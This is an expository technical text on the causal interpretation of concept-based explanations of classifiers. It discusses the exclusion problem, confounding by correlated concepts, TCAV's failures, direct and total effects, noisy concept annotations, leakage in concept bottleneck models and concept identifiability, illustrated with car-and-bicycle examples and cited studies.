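Philosophers know this as the exclusion problem, mostly from debates about the mind. If a brain state is enough to make my arm move, what is left for my belief to contribute? The usual assumption is that the belief *supervenes* on the brain state, meaning that the belief cannot change unless the brain state does. Baumgartner (2009), in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that Woodward's own theory of causation leads to the same conclusion. With an image in place of the brain, the argument runs as follows:

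1. A feature causes the output only if it is possible to change the output by intervening on the feature while holding fixed every variable that is not on the path between them. The intervention must also be independent of any cause that affects the output by another route.
2. The feature "shows a car" supervenes on the pixels but is not identical to them.
3. The pixels cause the output.
4. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so the pixels' route to the output does not pass through the feature.
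5. By step 1, we would have to change the feature without changing the pixels, which step 2 rules out. The feature therefore does not cause the output.

The argument assumes less than earlier versions did. It requires the pixels to be a cause of the output, but not a sufficient one, and it doesn't assume that outputs rarely have two sufficient causes at once.

Woodward rejects the first step as it applies here, arguing in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that such arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its lower-level realiser to match. The realiser is not a confounder. We would not test whether total cholesterol matters by changing it while holding both LDL and HDL fixed.

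In an earlier reply, from 2008, Woodward treated a causal claim as ill-defined if the necessary intervention was impossible. Baumgartner was not satisfied with this. Woodward's reply avoids the conclusion that beliefs cause nothing, but it doesn't establish that they cause anything. In a later paper, *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner acknowledges that several revised versions of the theory do allow higher-level causes.

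Woodward's reply is more useful for explaining models. If we held every pixel fixed, no feature of an image would ever affect a prediction, and we could not distinguish a classifier that responds to bicycles from one that responds to cars. But if the pixels may change along with the feature, the result can depend on *which* pixels change, so we need q again.

*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2008) treats causes as difference-makers and concludes that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the facts of the case. Suppose a classifier gives one output for every street with a car and another for every street without one. Removing the car then changes the output but repainting it doesn't, so it is reasonable to cite the car, rather than the exact pixels, as the cause. For the classifier that scores red cars at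 0.9 and white ones at 0.2, "a car" is too coarse a description of what makes the difference.

The objection affects the extracted concept Ĉ and the depicted concept C differently. If Ĉ is an entry in a table of annotations, we can overwrite it without changing any pixels, so exclusion doesn't explain why its effect is zero. If Ĉ instead means the property of being an image that the car detector marks "yes", it supervenes on the pixels, and both Baumgartner's argument and Woodward's reply apply. Setting this property means changing the image until the detector's mark changes. Adding a car would normally do that, but so might adding a poster of a car or changing scattered pixels in a way no person would notice. The model could respond very differently to these three changes.

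The depicted concept C affects the label through the pixels, so Baumgartner's first step does not require us to hold the pixels fixed. A smaller version of the problem remains in the street itself, because whether a car is present supervenes on which particular cars are present. Woodward's reply works here too, as long as someone specifies the cars.

### Making the question definite

The most direct remedy is to state the distribution of realisations along with the effect. Others can check the claim that "adding a car to this street raises the score by 0.33 on average if nine in ten of the cars are red", whereas "adding a car raises the score by 0.33" is incomplete. If we want to predict the model's behaviour in a particular city, the cars should have the colours that are common there, and the effect may differ in another city. Zhu and colleagues propose a restricted form of the natural realisation,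 which draws the details only from cases that agree on chosen background variables. For example, we could replace a street without a car with one that has a car but the same bicycles and weather. They show that this gives the right adjustment under a condition they call strong. The collection may also contain no suitable street.

We can also refine the concept. Replacing "car" with "red car" and "white car" gives two effects, +0.4 and −0.3, which don't depend on how common each colour is. Size, position and viewing angle may still matter, and an analyst can check this by running the model on many images of red cars and seeing how much the scores vary. Refining the concept until the scores don't vary at all would defeat the purpose, because the images in each group would have nothing in common except their score. The analyst has to stop when the remaining variation is small enough for the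 task.

If nobody knows the right distribution, we can report a range of effects. Spirtes and Scheines consider this the most informative answer available without further information, and a single number misleading unless it comes with a warning that other answers are possible. They also mention assigning probabilities to the possible realisations, or answering "can't tell". For our street, the effect of a car lies between −0.3 and +0.4, so we can't say that cars raise the score. If a white car had scored 0.6, the range would be +0.1 to +0.4, and the claim would hold for any mix of the two colours. The range still depends on which cars we allow. A car that fills the whole frame, or one with a bicycle painted on its door, might push the score close to 0 or 1, so whoever reports the range has to state whether it includes such cars.

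## How do correlated concepts make a harmless concept look like a cause?

The bicycle classifier ignores cars, yet it outputs "bicycle" for 90% of the street images with a car and for 10% of those without one. An analyst who sees only this difference of 0.8 may well conclude that cars influence the classifier. Sorting the images by whether they show a bicycle corrects the mistake:

| Images | Labelled "bicycle", with a car | Labelled "bicycle", without a car | Difference |
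|---|---|---|---|
| With a bicycle | 45 of 45 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Without a bicycle | 0 of 5 | 0 of 45 | 0 |
| All | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.8 |

Within each group, a car makes no difference. The 0.8 arises entirely because bicycles appear in 90% of the images with a car but only 10% of those without one.

### Comparing images that agree on the other concept

Let C be 1 if an image shows a car and 0 if not, and let B record bicycles in the same way. The observed average is a weighted sum over the two groups:

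E[Ŷ | C = c] = Σ_b E[Ŷ | C = c, B = b] · P(B = b | C = c).

The **adjustment formula** keeps the group averages but weights them by how common each group is in the whole collection:

E[Ŷ | do(C = c)] = Σ_b E[Ŷ | C = c, B = b] · P(B = b).

Half of the streets have a bicycle, so both weights are 0.5. With a car, the formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Without a car it also gives 0.5, so the effect of a car is 0.

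Adjusting for bicycles gives the right answer if, for example, busy streets attract both cars and bicycles. Busyness is then the confounder, but it affects the label only through what the picture shows. Among pictures that all contain bicycles, or all lack them, busyness no longer makes the label correlate with cars, so we don't need to record it. If the classifier also reacted to motorbikes, and these were more common near cars, we would have to adjust for them too, which is impossible if nobody listed them as a concept. The formula also assumes that cars and bicycles are recorded correctly.

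Adjusting for the whole input failed because no image had both marks. Adjusting for bicycles works because some streets have a car and some don't, both among streets with bicycles and among those without. Suppose cars never appear without bicycles, and the collection has 45 images with both, 5 with only a bicycle and 50 with neither. The formula now requires the average label for streets with a car and no bicycle, but the collection has no such streets. We still know that a car makes no difference on streets with a bicycle, but we can't tell whether it would make a difference on the other half.

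Two classifiers would produce these same records. One outputs "bicycle" when there is a bicycle, and the other when there is a bicycle or a car. The effect of a car is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because putting a car in every street would raise the second classifier's share of "bicycle" labels from 0.5 to 1. The records are consistent with any effect from 0 to 0.5, and more images of the same kind would not narrow that range. If cars and bicycles always appeared together, the range would extend from 0 to 1, because a classifier that responds only to cars would also fit the records.

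Statistical software may not warn the analyst about this. Fitting the equation Ŷ = a + b·B + c·C to the 100 images gives a perfect fit with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which looks like proof that cars don't matter. But by using this equation, we assume that a car adds the same amount to Ŷ whether or not there is a bicycle. That is true of only one of the two classifiers, and we can't tell from the images which one we have.

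### A network that ignores colour

Goyal and colleagues defined the concept effect in order to separate concepts that change a model's output from concepts that merely accompany it. Their structural causal model has two equations, which in the notation used here are

- (C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = u(ε_C)
- X = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_X)

The function u generates all the concepts together from the noise ε_C, so they may be correlated in any way. The function g turns them into an image, using further noise ε_X for everything else in the image. To carry out do(C₀ = 1), we draw the concepts as usual, overwrite C₀ with 1, and pass the result to g. The other concepts keep their values.

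The definition assumes that one concept can change alone. Goyal and colleagues point out that this may fail if some concepts exclude each other. For example, if "day" and "night" are both on the list, we can't turn a daytime scene into night and leave "day" unchanged.

One experiment used images that each contained a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. When the network was trained on a balanced dataset, colour had no effect on its output, and TCAV also rated colour unimportant. In a biased dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, recolouring a bar still did not change the network's label, so the true effect of colour was 0. However, the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

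Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation made TCAV's result misleading. If most of the red example images show horizontal bars, the direction that separates red from green in the activations will also point towards "horizontal". A small step in that direction then raises the "horizontal" output, even in a network that does not use colour. If the output rises for every image, however slightly, the TCAV score is 1.0.

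Bjøru and colleagues found a similar conflict in a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as attractive or not. Among people whom it labelled "not attractive", arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. The researchers then edited only the eyebrows in photographs of young people from this group. Adding arches changed the label to "attractive" for 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men who lacked them, while removing arches did so for 8.5% of the women and 21.4% of the men who had them. The two methods therefore gave opposite directions for the effect. The difference in size between the scores and the percentages is weak evidence of a conflict, because TCAV counts any rise in the output and the edits count only changed labels. Bjøru and colleagues suggest correlated concepts as a possible reason for the conflict, though their image generator was also imperfect.

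### Estimating the effect with generated images

Researchers can recolour the bar images. For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues considered adjusting for confounders but decided not to rely on it. They argue that nobody knows the complete causal graph behind natural images, so we can't account for every confounder. Conditioning on the pixels doesn't help either, because the concepts cause the pixels.

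They used a conditional variational autoencoder instead. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder builds an image from a code, a class label and a concept value. It offers two ways to estimate the effect:

- **Decoder only:** Draw a random code, generate one image with the concept and one without it, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two.
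- **Encoder and decoder:** Encode a real image, generate a version with the concept switched, and compare the output for the real image with the output for the generated one.

In three of the datasets, the researchers controlled how the images were made, so they knew the true effect. These were the set of bars, a set of coloured digits, and photographs of bathrooms and showers with a cut-out object pasted in, always in the same place. The table below covers the bars and the pasted object. Its percentages give the share of images in each of the two classes that have the concept, and the plain difference is calculated without any adjustment or intervention.

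| Concept and its share in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
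| Pasted object, 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

The plain difference is too large in every row. The decoder alone comes close to the true effect, with a largest error of about 0.06. The method that starts from real images often finds only half the effect, and in one case it finds 0.04 instead of 0.39. This is a serious weakness, because it is the only one of the two that can explain the prediction for a particular photograph. It did much better on the coloured digits, where both estimates were within 0.005 of the truth. (TCAV scores are not estimates of the same quantity, so their distance from the true effect matters less than the fact that they are high even when the effect is 0.)

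The true effect of blond hair on a classifier of men and women was unknown for photographs of celebrities, so the researchers took their reference values from StarGAN, another image generator. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blond, the reference was 0.523. The decoder gave 0.585, the two networks together gave 0.513, and the plain difference was 0.752. The decoder and the two networks could be close to the reference because their generator and StarGAN make the same mistake.

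Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may confuse correlated concepts, for instance by drawing cars when it should draw bicycles. They suggest two checks, which they ran on the coloured digits. The digit's own class should have a large effect, and they estimated it at 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. (Switching completely from one digit to another changes two of the ten output probabilities by 1, an average of 0.2.) A dummy concept assigned by coin toss should have no effect, and its estimate was 0.003. Failing either check would be a bad sign, but passing both doesn't prove that the generator keeps correlated concepts separate. A coin toss is unrelated to everything else in the image, so the dummy concept can't show whether the generator mixes up two concepts that usually occur together.

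### When the model has learned the correlated concept

The network's output didn't depend on colour when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. When the shares were 99% and 1%, recolouring a bar changed the output by 0.58 on average. Being red doesn't make a bar horizontal in either dataset, but in the second it makes the network more likely to output "horizontal".

People often call both correlations "spurious", which hides this difference. If a model has learned to use a correlated concept as a shortcut, then the concept causes its predictions, even if it has nothing to do with the true label. For example, a street classifier that outputs "bicycle" whenever it detects a car would be right on 90 of the 100 original images. The adjustment formula would give an effect of 1 for cars, correctly identifying them as the cause of the labels. If the model hasn't learned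 to use the concept, the correlation misleads only the person explaining the model.

A model may not use a correlation in its training data, even a strong one. Goyal and colleagues had to choose bathrooms and showers, which are hard to tell apart, because the classifiers tended to ignore the pasted object when the classes were easier to distinguish. On the coloured digits, a large network relied on colour more than simpler networks did. We therefore have to examine the model as well as its training data.

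The misleading correlation may come from the data used to examine a model rather than the data used to train it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin, some of which showed melanoma, a skin cancer. In some training sets, they added a mark resembling a microscope lens to a share of the melanoma images. They then took a classifier trained without the mark and examined it on new images in which the correlation between the mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The mark's share of the total score from linear probes rose to as much as 12%, although the classifier had not changed.

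Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the listed concepts and the true label together to calculate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each accounts for and how much remains unexplained. For the clean classifier, it attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers. For classifiers trained with the mark, the mark's share of the final output, relative to the other listed concepts, rose to 43% as it became more common in the melanoma images.

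Rane and colleagues take 0 as the right answer for the clean classifier, because it can't have learned to use a mark it never saw. But an unfamiliar mark might still affect the output, for example by hiding part of the skin. Checking this would require running the classifier on the same image with and without the mark.

ICON also has trouble when concepts always appear together, as in the example of cars and bicycles. If two concepts account for the same variation, the data do not determine how to divide it between them. By convention, ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger contributor, which reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that the model uses. Rane and colleagues leave open when ICON's results have a causal interpretation, and they recommend further tests of any concept it identifies.

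In one such case, a network detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed more of the network's final output to the person's sex than to any other concept. Accuracy fell to 53.3% after the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. This drop suggests that the first network relied on sex, but the evidence is indirect because the retrained network is a different model.

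### Searching for concepts with impact

Most methods for discovering concepts look for features that can be used to recover the model's predictions, and a feature that merely correlates with the real cause can meet that criterion. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* describes HI-Concept, a method that tries to avoid this. It trains a small network to compress a language model's activations into a few concepts, usually ten, and to rebuild the activations from them. The rest of the language model then computes a prediction from the rebuilt activations.

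During training, the method rewards the network for accurate rebuilding and for predictions that match the original ones. It also switches off randomly chosen concepts and rewards the network if the predictions change. A concept that merely accompanies the real cause should have an impact near 0, so switching it off should bring little reward.

The reward for impact raised the average change in output from 0.029 to 0.058 on news articles classified by the language model BERT, and the rebuilt activations still reproduced 99.9% of the original predictions. The researchers also made artificial images in which only five of fifteen shapes determined the label, and varied how strongly the other ten were correlated with those five. As the correlation increased, HI-Concept's lead in impact over an earlier method, ConceptSHAP, grew from 0.032 to 0.054. But for a smaller model trained on the news articles,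 another method had an impact of 0.049, compared with 0.045 for HI-Concept.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers measured success by nearly the same quantity they had trained the method to increase. A concept's impact also doesn't show what the concept represents. A feature that responds to both cars and bicycles would have a large impact on the bicycle classifier, but an analyst who named it "car" would still be wrong. HI-Concept also assumes that the concepts do not affect each other.

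### Effects that pass through other concepts

Concepts often affect each other. A concept's **total effect** includes the changes it causes in other concepts, whereas its **direct effect** is what remains when the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues define the concept effect with the other concepts fixed, so it is a direct effect with respect to the concepts on the list.

Bjøru and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. Their age classifier labelled a photograph of a woman "young". Making her look older without changing her hair colour or glasses did not change the label, so the direct effect was 0. But the label changed when the edited image also included grey hair or glasses, both of which become more likely with age in their causal model. When these changes were allowed for, the probability that the classifier would have labelled her "old" if she had been older was 0.121.

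The same happened with make-up in the attractiveness classifier. Among young women without make-up whom the classifier labelled "not attractive", adding make-up alone changed the label with probability 0.353. The probability rose to 0.410 when make-up could also affect the appearance of the nose and eyebrows.

The size of a concept's direct effect depends on which other concepts are on the list. If "grey hair" is not listed, an image generator may add grey hair when it makes someone look older, and the grey hair's influence on the predicted label then counts towards the direct effect of age.

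Which effect we need depends on what we want to know. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) examines whether language models explain their own answers faithfully. It uses direct effects, on the reasoning that an explanation should mention the concepts that influenced the answer directly, not those that influenced it only by changing other concepts. The benchmark *LIBERTy* uses total effects. In its artificial job applications, gender affects the true hiring label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. When the researchers change an applicant's gender, they work out how these other concepts would change before a language model rewrites the application. A screening model that uses only education and experience would therefore show a total effect of gender but no direct effect. An employer worried about unequal outcomes would want to know the total effect, while a programmer checking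 whether the model uses gender itself would want to know the direct effect.

The 100 street images are consistent with a total effect of either 0 or 0.8 for cars. The effect is 0 if busy streets attract both cars and bicycles. But cars might bring bicycles with them, because couriers collect parcels from parked cars. If this meant that 90% of streets with a car had a bicycle, compared with 10% of the others, the table of images would be the same. Adding a car to every street would then put bicycles in 90% of them, so the total effect would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The direct effect is 0 in both cases. Adjusting for bicycles removes a misleading correlation in the first case but a real effect in the second, so the analyst needs to know why cars and bicycles appear together before deciding whether to adjust.

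Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several ways in which a feature can be relevant to an outcome. The feature may be associated with the outcome, it may remain associated among cases that agree on all other features, changing it alone may change a function's output, or intervening on it may change the distribution of the outcome. They prove that association with the outcome and a causal effect on it coincide if the feature's values are assigned at random and consistency and positivity hold. Tossing a coin to decide which streets get a car would meet these conditions if the details of the cars were also specified.

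In one simulation, each real cause was closely correlated with a feature that had no effect on the outcome. Ranking features by their correlation with the outcome made these features look like causes. A method called knockoffs, which tests whether a feature adds information about the outcome beyond what all the others provide, distinguished them from the real causes more reliably as the sample grew. In another simulation, one feature caused a second, the second caused a third, and only the third directly affected the outcome. The first two were also causes, but they added no information once the third was known, so this kind of test would miss them.

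Raskutti and colleagues also discuss an outcome that is 1 if exactly one of two independent features is present. If each feature is present half the time, neither is associated with the outcome on its own. The three cases compare as follows:

| Concept | Associated with the label | Associated among images that agree on the other concept | Changing it alone can change the output | Average total effect |
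|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, when busy streets attract both | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Car, when cars bring bicycles | yes | no | no | 0.8 |
| One of two features, when the output is 1 for exactly one | no | yes | yes | 0 |

In the last row, adding the concept changes the output from 0 to 1 if the other concept is absent, and from 1 to 0 if it is present. These changes cancel out, so the average effect is 0 even though the model responds to the concept in every image. Reporting the effect separately, as +1 for images without the other concept and −1 for images with it, would show that the model responds.

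## What if the extracted concept is not quite the concept it is named after?

Comparing images that all contain bicycles, or that all lack them, correctly showed that cars have no effect on the first bicycle classifier. This worked because the records of cars and bicycles were exact. An analyst usually has only an extracted concept, which is a measurement of what the image shows and is sometimes wrong.

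### A bicycle detector that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a program marks whether each image shows a bicycle and is right 90% of the time, regardless of what else the image shows. We use ten times as many streets as before, in the same proportions, to keep the counts whole: 450 with a bicycle and a car, 50 with only a bicycle, 50 with only a car, and 450 with neither. The classifier still outputs "bicycle" exactly when there is one, and the record of cars is still exact.

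1. Of the 500 images with a car, 450 show a bicycle. The detector marks 405 of these "yes", along with 5 of the 50 that show no bicycle. That makes 410 images marked "yes", and the classifier labels 405 of them "bicycle".
2. The other 90 images with a car have the mark "no", but 45 of them do show a bicycle.
3. Of the 500 images without a car, 50 show a bicycle. The detector marks 45 of these "yes", along with 45 of the 450 that show none. That makes 90 images marked "yes", and the classifier labels half of them "bicycle".
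4. The other 410 images without a car have the mark "no", and 5 of them show a bicycle.

| Detector's mark | Labelled "bicycle", with a car | Labelled "bicycle", without a car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bicycle: yes" | 405 of 410 (0.988) | 45 of 90 (0.500) | 0.488 |
| "bicycle: no" | 45 of 90 (0.500) | 5 of 410 (0.012) | 0.488 |

Each mark appears on half of the images, so the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 0.488 + 0.5 × 0.488, or about 0.49, whereas the true effect of a car is 0.

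The adjustment fails because images with the same mark can still differ in whether they show a bicycle. If an image marked "yes" also has a car, it almost certainly shows a bicycle. If it has no car, there is an even chance that the mark is a false alarm. The car therefore provides information about the bicycle that the mark does not, and the formula attributes this information to the car.

We can also read the table downwards to estimate the effect of a bicycle. Among images with a car, the share of "bicycle" labels is 0.988 when the mark is "yes" and 0.5 when it is "no", and the gap is the same among images without a car. So a bicycle's apparent effect is also 0.49, although its true effect is 1. The analyst would conclude that the classifier relies equally on cars and bicycles.

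With a detector that is right 80% of the time, the apparent effect of a car is 0.67. It falls to 0.32 at 95% accuracy and to 0.08 at 99%. More images would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

If we know the detector's error rate, we can correct the counts. Of the 450 images with a car and the label "bicycle", 405 have the mark "yes". If b of the 450 really show a bicycle, then 0.9b + 0.1(450 − b) = 405, so b = 450. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the exact counts. But the correction assumes that the detector is equally reliable whether or not there is a car, and whichever label the classifier gives. A detector that misses bicycles partly hidden behind cars would violate this assumption.

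A detector's average accuracy does not show whether its errors are concentrated on particular concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type. A language model and a simulated expert each judged about 80% of the parts correctly. When the researchers used these judgements to correct a concept bottleneck model, the expert's produced 42% of the improvement that perfect judgements would have, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, while the language model's were concentrated on the robots' knees, which the bottleneck model also got wrong most often.

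### Using the true label to clean up the concepts

Human annotators make errors that depend on the scene too. In one photograph, an annotator recorded a green back and tail on a pelagic cormorant, probably because of reflections and the colour of the image. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) try to remove such errors in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*. They noticed that a network could predict 112 of the 312 bird concepts more accurately from the photograph than from the bird's species. This could be due to noise in the annotations, or to a hidden factor such as lighting that affects both the photograph and the annotator.

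Their causal graph runs from the true label Y to the bird's real traits D, and from there to the input X. A hidden factor U affects both the input and the recorded concept:

- D = f₁(Y) + noise
- recorded concept = D + h(U)
- X = f₂(U, D) + f₃(Y) + noise

The term f₃(Y) allows the species to affect the photograph through traits that nobody listed.

They then borrow a technique from economics. An **instrumental variable** affects the variable we are interested in but is independent of the hidden common cause. We can replace the contaminated variable with the part of it that the instrument predicts, because this part contains none of the hidden factor's influence. Bahadori and Heckerman use the true label as the instrument, which requires U to be independent of species. The method has three steps:

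1. Predict the recorded concept from the species. For the birds, this amounts to averaging the annotations within each species. The average for "green back" among pelagic cormorants is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Train a network to predict these values from the photographs.
3. Train another network to predict the species from the output of the first.

For the photograph of the cormorant, the annotator's value for "green back" was 1 and the method's was 0.11.

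In synthetic data with known concepts, the ordinary procedure stayed biased no matter how many examples it had, and the new method came closer to the truth. With enough data, the new method recovered the concepts perfectly when the hidden factor and the label affected them in separate directions. On the bird photographs, the new method's top five predictions included the correct species 49.3% of the time, versus 39.5% for the ordinary bottleneck. Bahadori and Heckerman also removed the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained the label predictor. Relative to its starting point, accuracy held up better with the new method's ranking.

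The gain in accuracy is weak evidence of better concepts, because step 1 computes the training targets from the species, so a network that learns these targets is partly learning to recognise species. Like Koh and colleagues' majority vote within species, the method may also replace a correct annotation of an unusual bird with a wrong one. Hidden factors may well depend on species, since people photograph seabirds near water.

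A more basic limitation for our purposes is that the graph contains the true label Y but not the prediction Ŷ. Suppose a classifier labels the photograph "pelagic cormorant" because of the green reflection. An explanation of the prediction should then mention green, but the method removes it as an error. Using Ŷ as the instrument instead of Y doesn't solve this. The model computes Ŷ from the photograph, which U affects, so Ŷ is generally not independent of U.

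### Scores that carry more than the named concept

A concept score can agree perfectly with the depicted concept and still carry other information. Imagine a street classifier with a bottleneck that contains only one concept, "car":

| What the image shows | Score for "car" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle and a car | 0.9 | bicycle |
| A car, no bicycle | 0.8 | no bicycle |
| A bicycle, no car | 0.2 | bicycle |
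| Neither | 0.1 | no bicycle |

Suppose a model gives each street scene a "car" score and computes its label from that score alone. If we count scores above 0.5 as "car: yes", the answer is right every time. But the score also encodes whether there is a bicycle, and the model uses this information to choose the label. Researchers call this **leakage**. The "car" score causes the predicted label, but adding a car to the street doesn't change that label.

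Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave an early demonstration with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true concept values were useless and a predictor that used them should have been right 50% of the time. A network trained on the concept scores instead was right 69% of the time.

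The network that produced the scores had never been trained on the odd-or-even task. Its scores leaked information because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs among the other digits. The scores therefore preserve some of the overall arrangement of the data, which a second network can use.

Leakage can be greater when the concepts and the label are learned together. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. They measured performance by the chance that a random case with label 1 gets a higher score than a random case with label 0. Predicting the label from the true values of the two concepts gives 0.875, but the bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained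 information about the third number. Adding a spare slot for the missing concept didn't reliably keep this information out of the other two.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 is an obvious remedy. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50% on artificial data where the concepts carried no information about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounded scores can leak information too. In their digit data, even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the images than one might expect.

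### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and the mutual information I(C; Y) is how much of this uncertainty disappears once we know C. The leakage about the label in one concept score is

max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y)).

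In the street example, half of the images show a bicycle, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a car removes 0.53 bits of the uncertainty, and knowing the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.47. A similar formula measures how much more information the scores contain about each other than the true concepts do.

Two models can be equally accurate and differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained one such pair on images of simple shapes, and both models got practically every concept and label right. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true concept values. One model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss of accuracy and the leakage about the label ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for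 an older measure.

Leakage increased when training put little weight on getting the concepts right, and when the scores could hold more information than the yes-or-no annotations. An incomplete list of concepts and a label predictor too simple for the true relationship between concepts and label also caused leakage. Increasing that weight reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

Such measures need true concept values and must estimate mutual information from a limited sample. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and found that its stability depended on which classifier they used for the estimate. They tested it mainly on synthetic data.

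Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler test that doesn't require true concept values. They rounded a model's concept scores, so that 0.9 became 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model classifies as present, so a model that used only those classifications should predict the same labels. For robots whose concept labels came from a vision-language model, replacing the scores with true concept values had lowered a bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the scores lowered accuracy by a similar amount, which suggests that the model had relied on information in the exact scores. Some of that information may be harmless, since a score of 0.6 can also reflect real uncertainty about whether the concept is present.

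### Can leakage be acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary because real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts may be too inaccurate to be useful. On this account, leakage is benign if the additional information makes up for what the concept list leaves out, and if each concept's own information sits in a separate part of the representation, so that someone can overwrite the concept without destroying the rest.

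One experiment used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck without leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed variables reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the bottleneck's. Its training included a penalty for wrong labels when the true concept values replaced the scores. For a typical species, this model shared 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted variables with the bottleneck. When trained without the penalty, it shared only 2.0.

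This is a good argument against treating all leakage alike. If the additional information has its own variables, we can still ask what changing "black wings" does while those variables stay fixed. But the 500 unnamed variables also cause the prediction, and much of the model's accuracy depends on them. The concepts therefore explain only part of the prediction, as Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges. If the additional information is in the concept's own score, as in the street example, the explanation is wrong about what caused the prediction.

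### Different concepts that fit equally well

Unsupervised methods start without a named concept, so there is nothing to compare their scores with. Another problem is that the same activations can be divided into concepts in many ways.

Suppose a layer of the first bicycle classifier records the number of bicycles, b, and the number of cars, c, and that the output is simply b. One method describes the layer with the concepts "bicycles" and "cars". Another finds "cars" and "surplus of bicycles over cars", s = b − c. Both pairs reproduce the activations exactly, and both give the correct output:

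- output = 1 × b + 0 × c
- output = 1 × s + 1 × c

Cars have no influence in the first description, but in the second they matter as much as the surplus does. The second calculation is also correct, because adding a car while keeping the surplus fixed means adding a bicycle too. Here the discovery method, rather than the analyst, determines what stays fixed.

A preference for sparse features, as in sparse autoencoders, doesn't necessarily lead to the familiar concepts. In the original 100 images, separate features for "bicycle" and "car" would average one active feature per image, while the features "bicycle and car together", "bicycle alone" and "car alone" would average only 0.55. The sparser description therefore has a feature for the combination, because cars and bicycles so often appear together.

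Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, work out when a method is guaranteed to find the right concepts. They assume that a known number of true concepts generated the images, and they count a method as successful if it recovers each one, apart from the order and scale. The activations must also be a linear mixture of the concepts from which all of them are recoverable. They give four sets of conditions:

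| Method | Distribution of the true concepts | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes the concepts in directions at right angles |
| Independent component analysis | Independent, with at most one following a normal distribution | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any | Small changes to different concepts affect different pixels |
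| Independent mechanisms | Any | The pixel changes are at right angles, and their relative sizes differ between two images |

The last two methods are new. They allow correlated concepts and require the network to ignore any change to the image that the concepts could not have produced. The condition on relative sizes rules out cases like a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky". If both parts always affected the pixels equally strongly, the data would fit "upper sky" and "lower sky" just as well.

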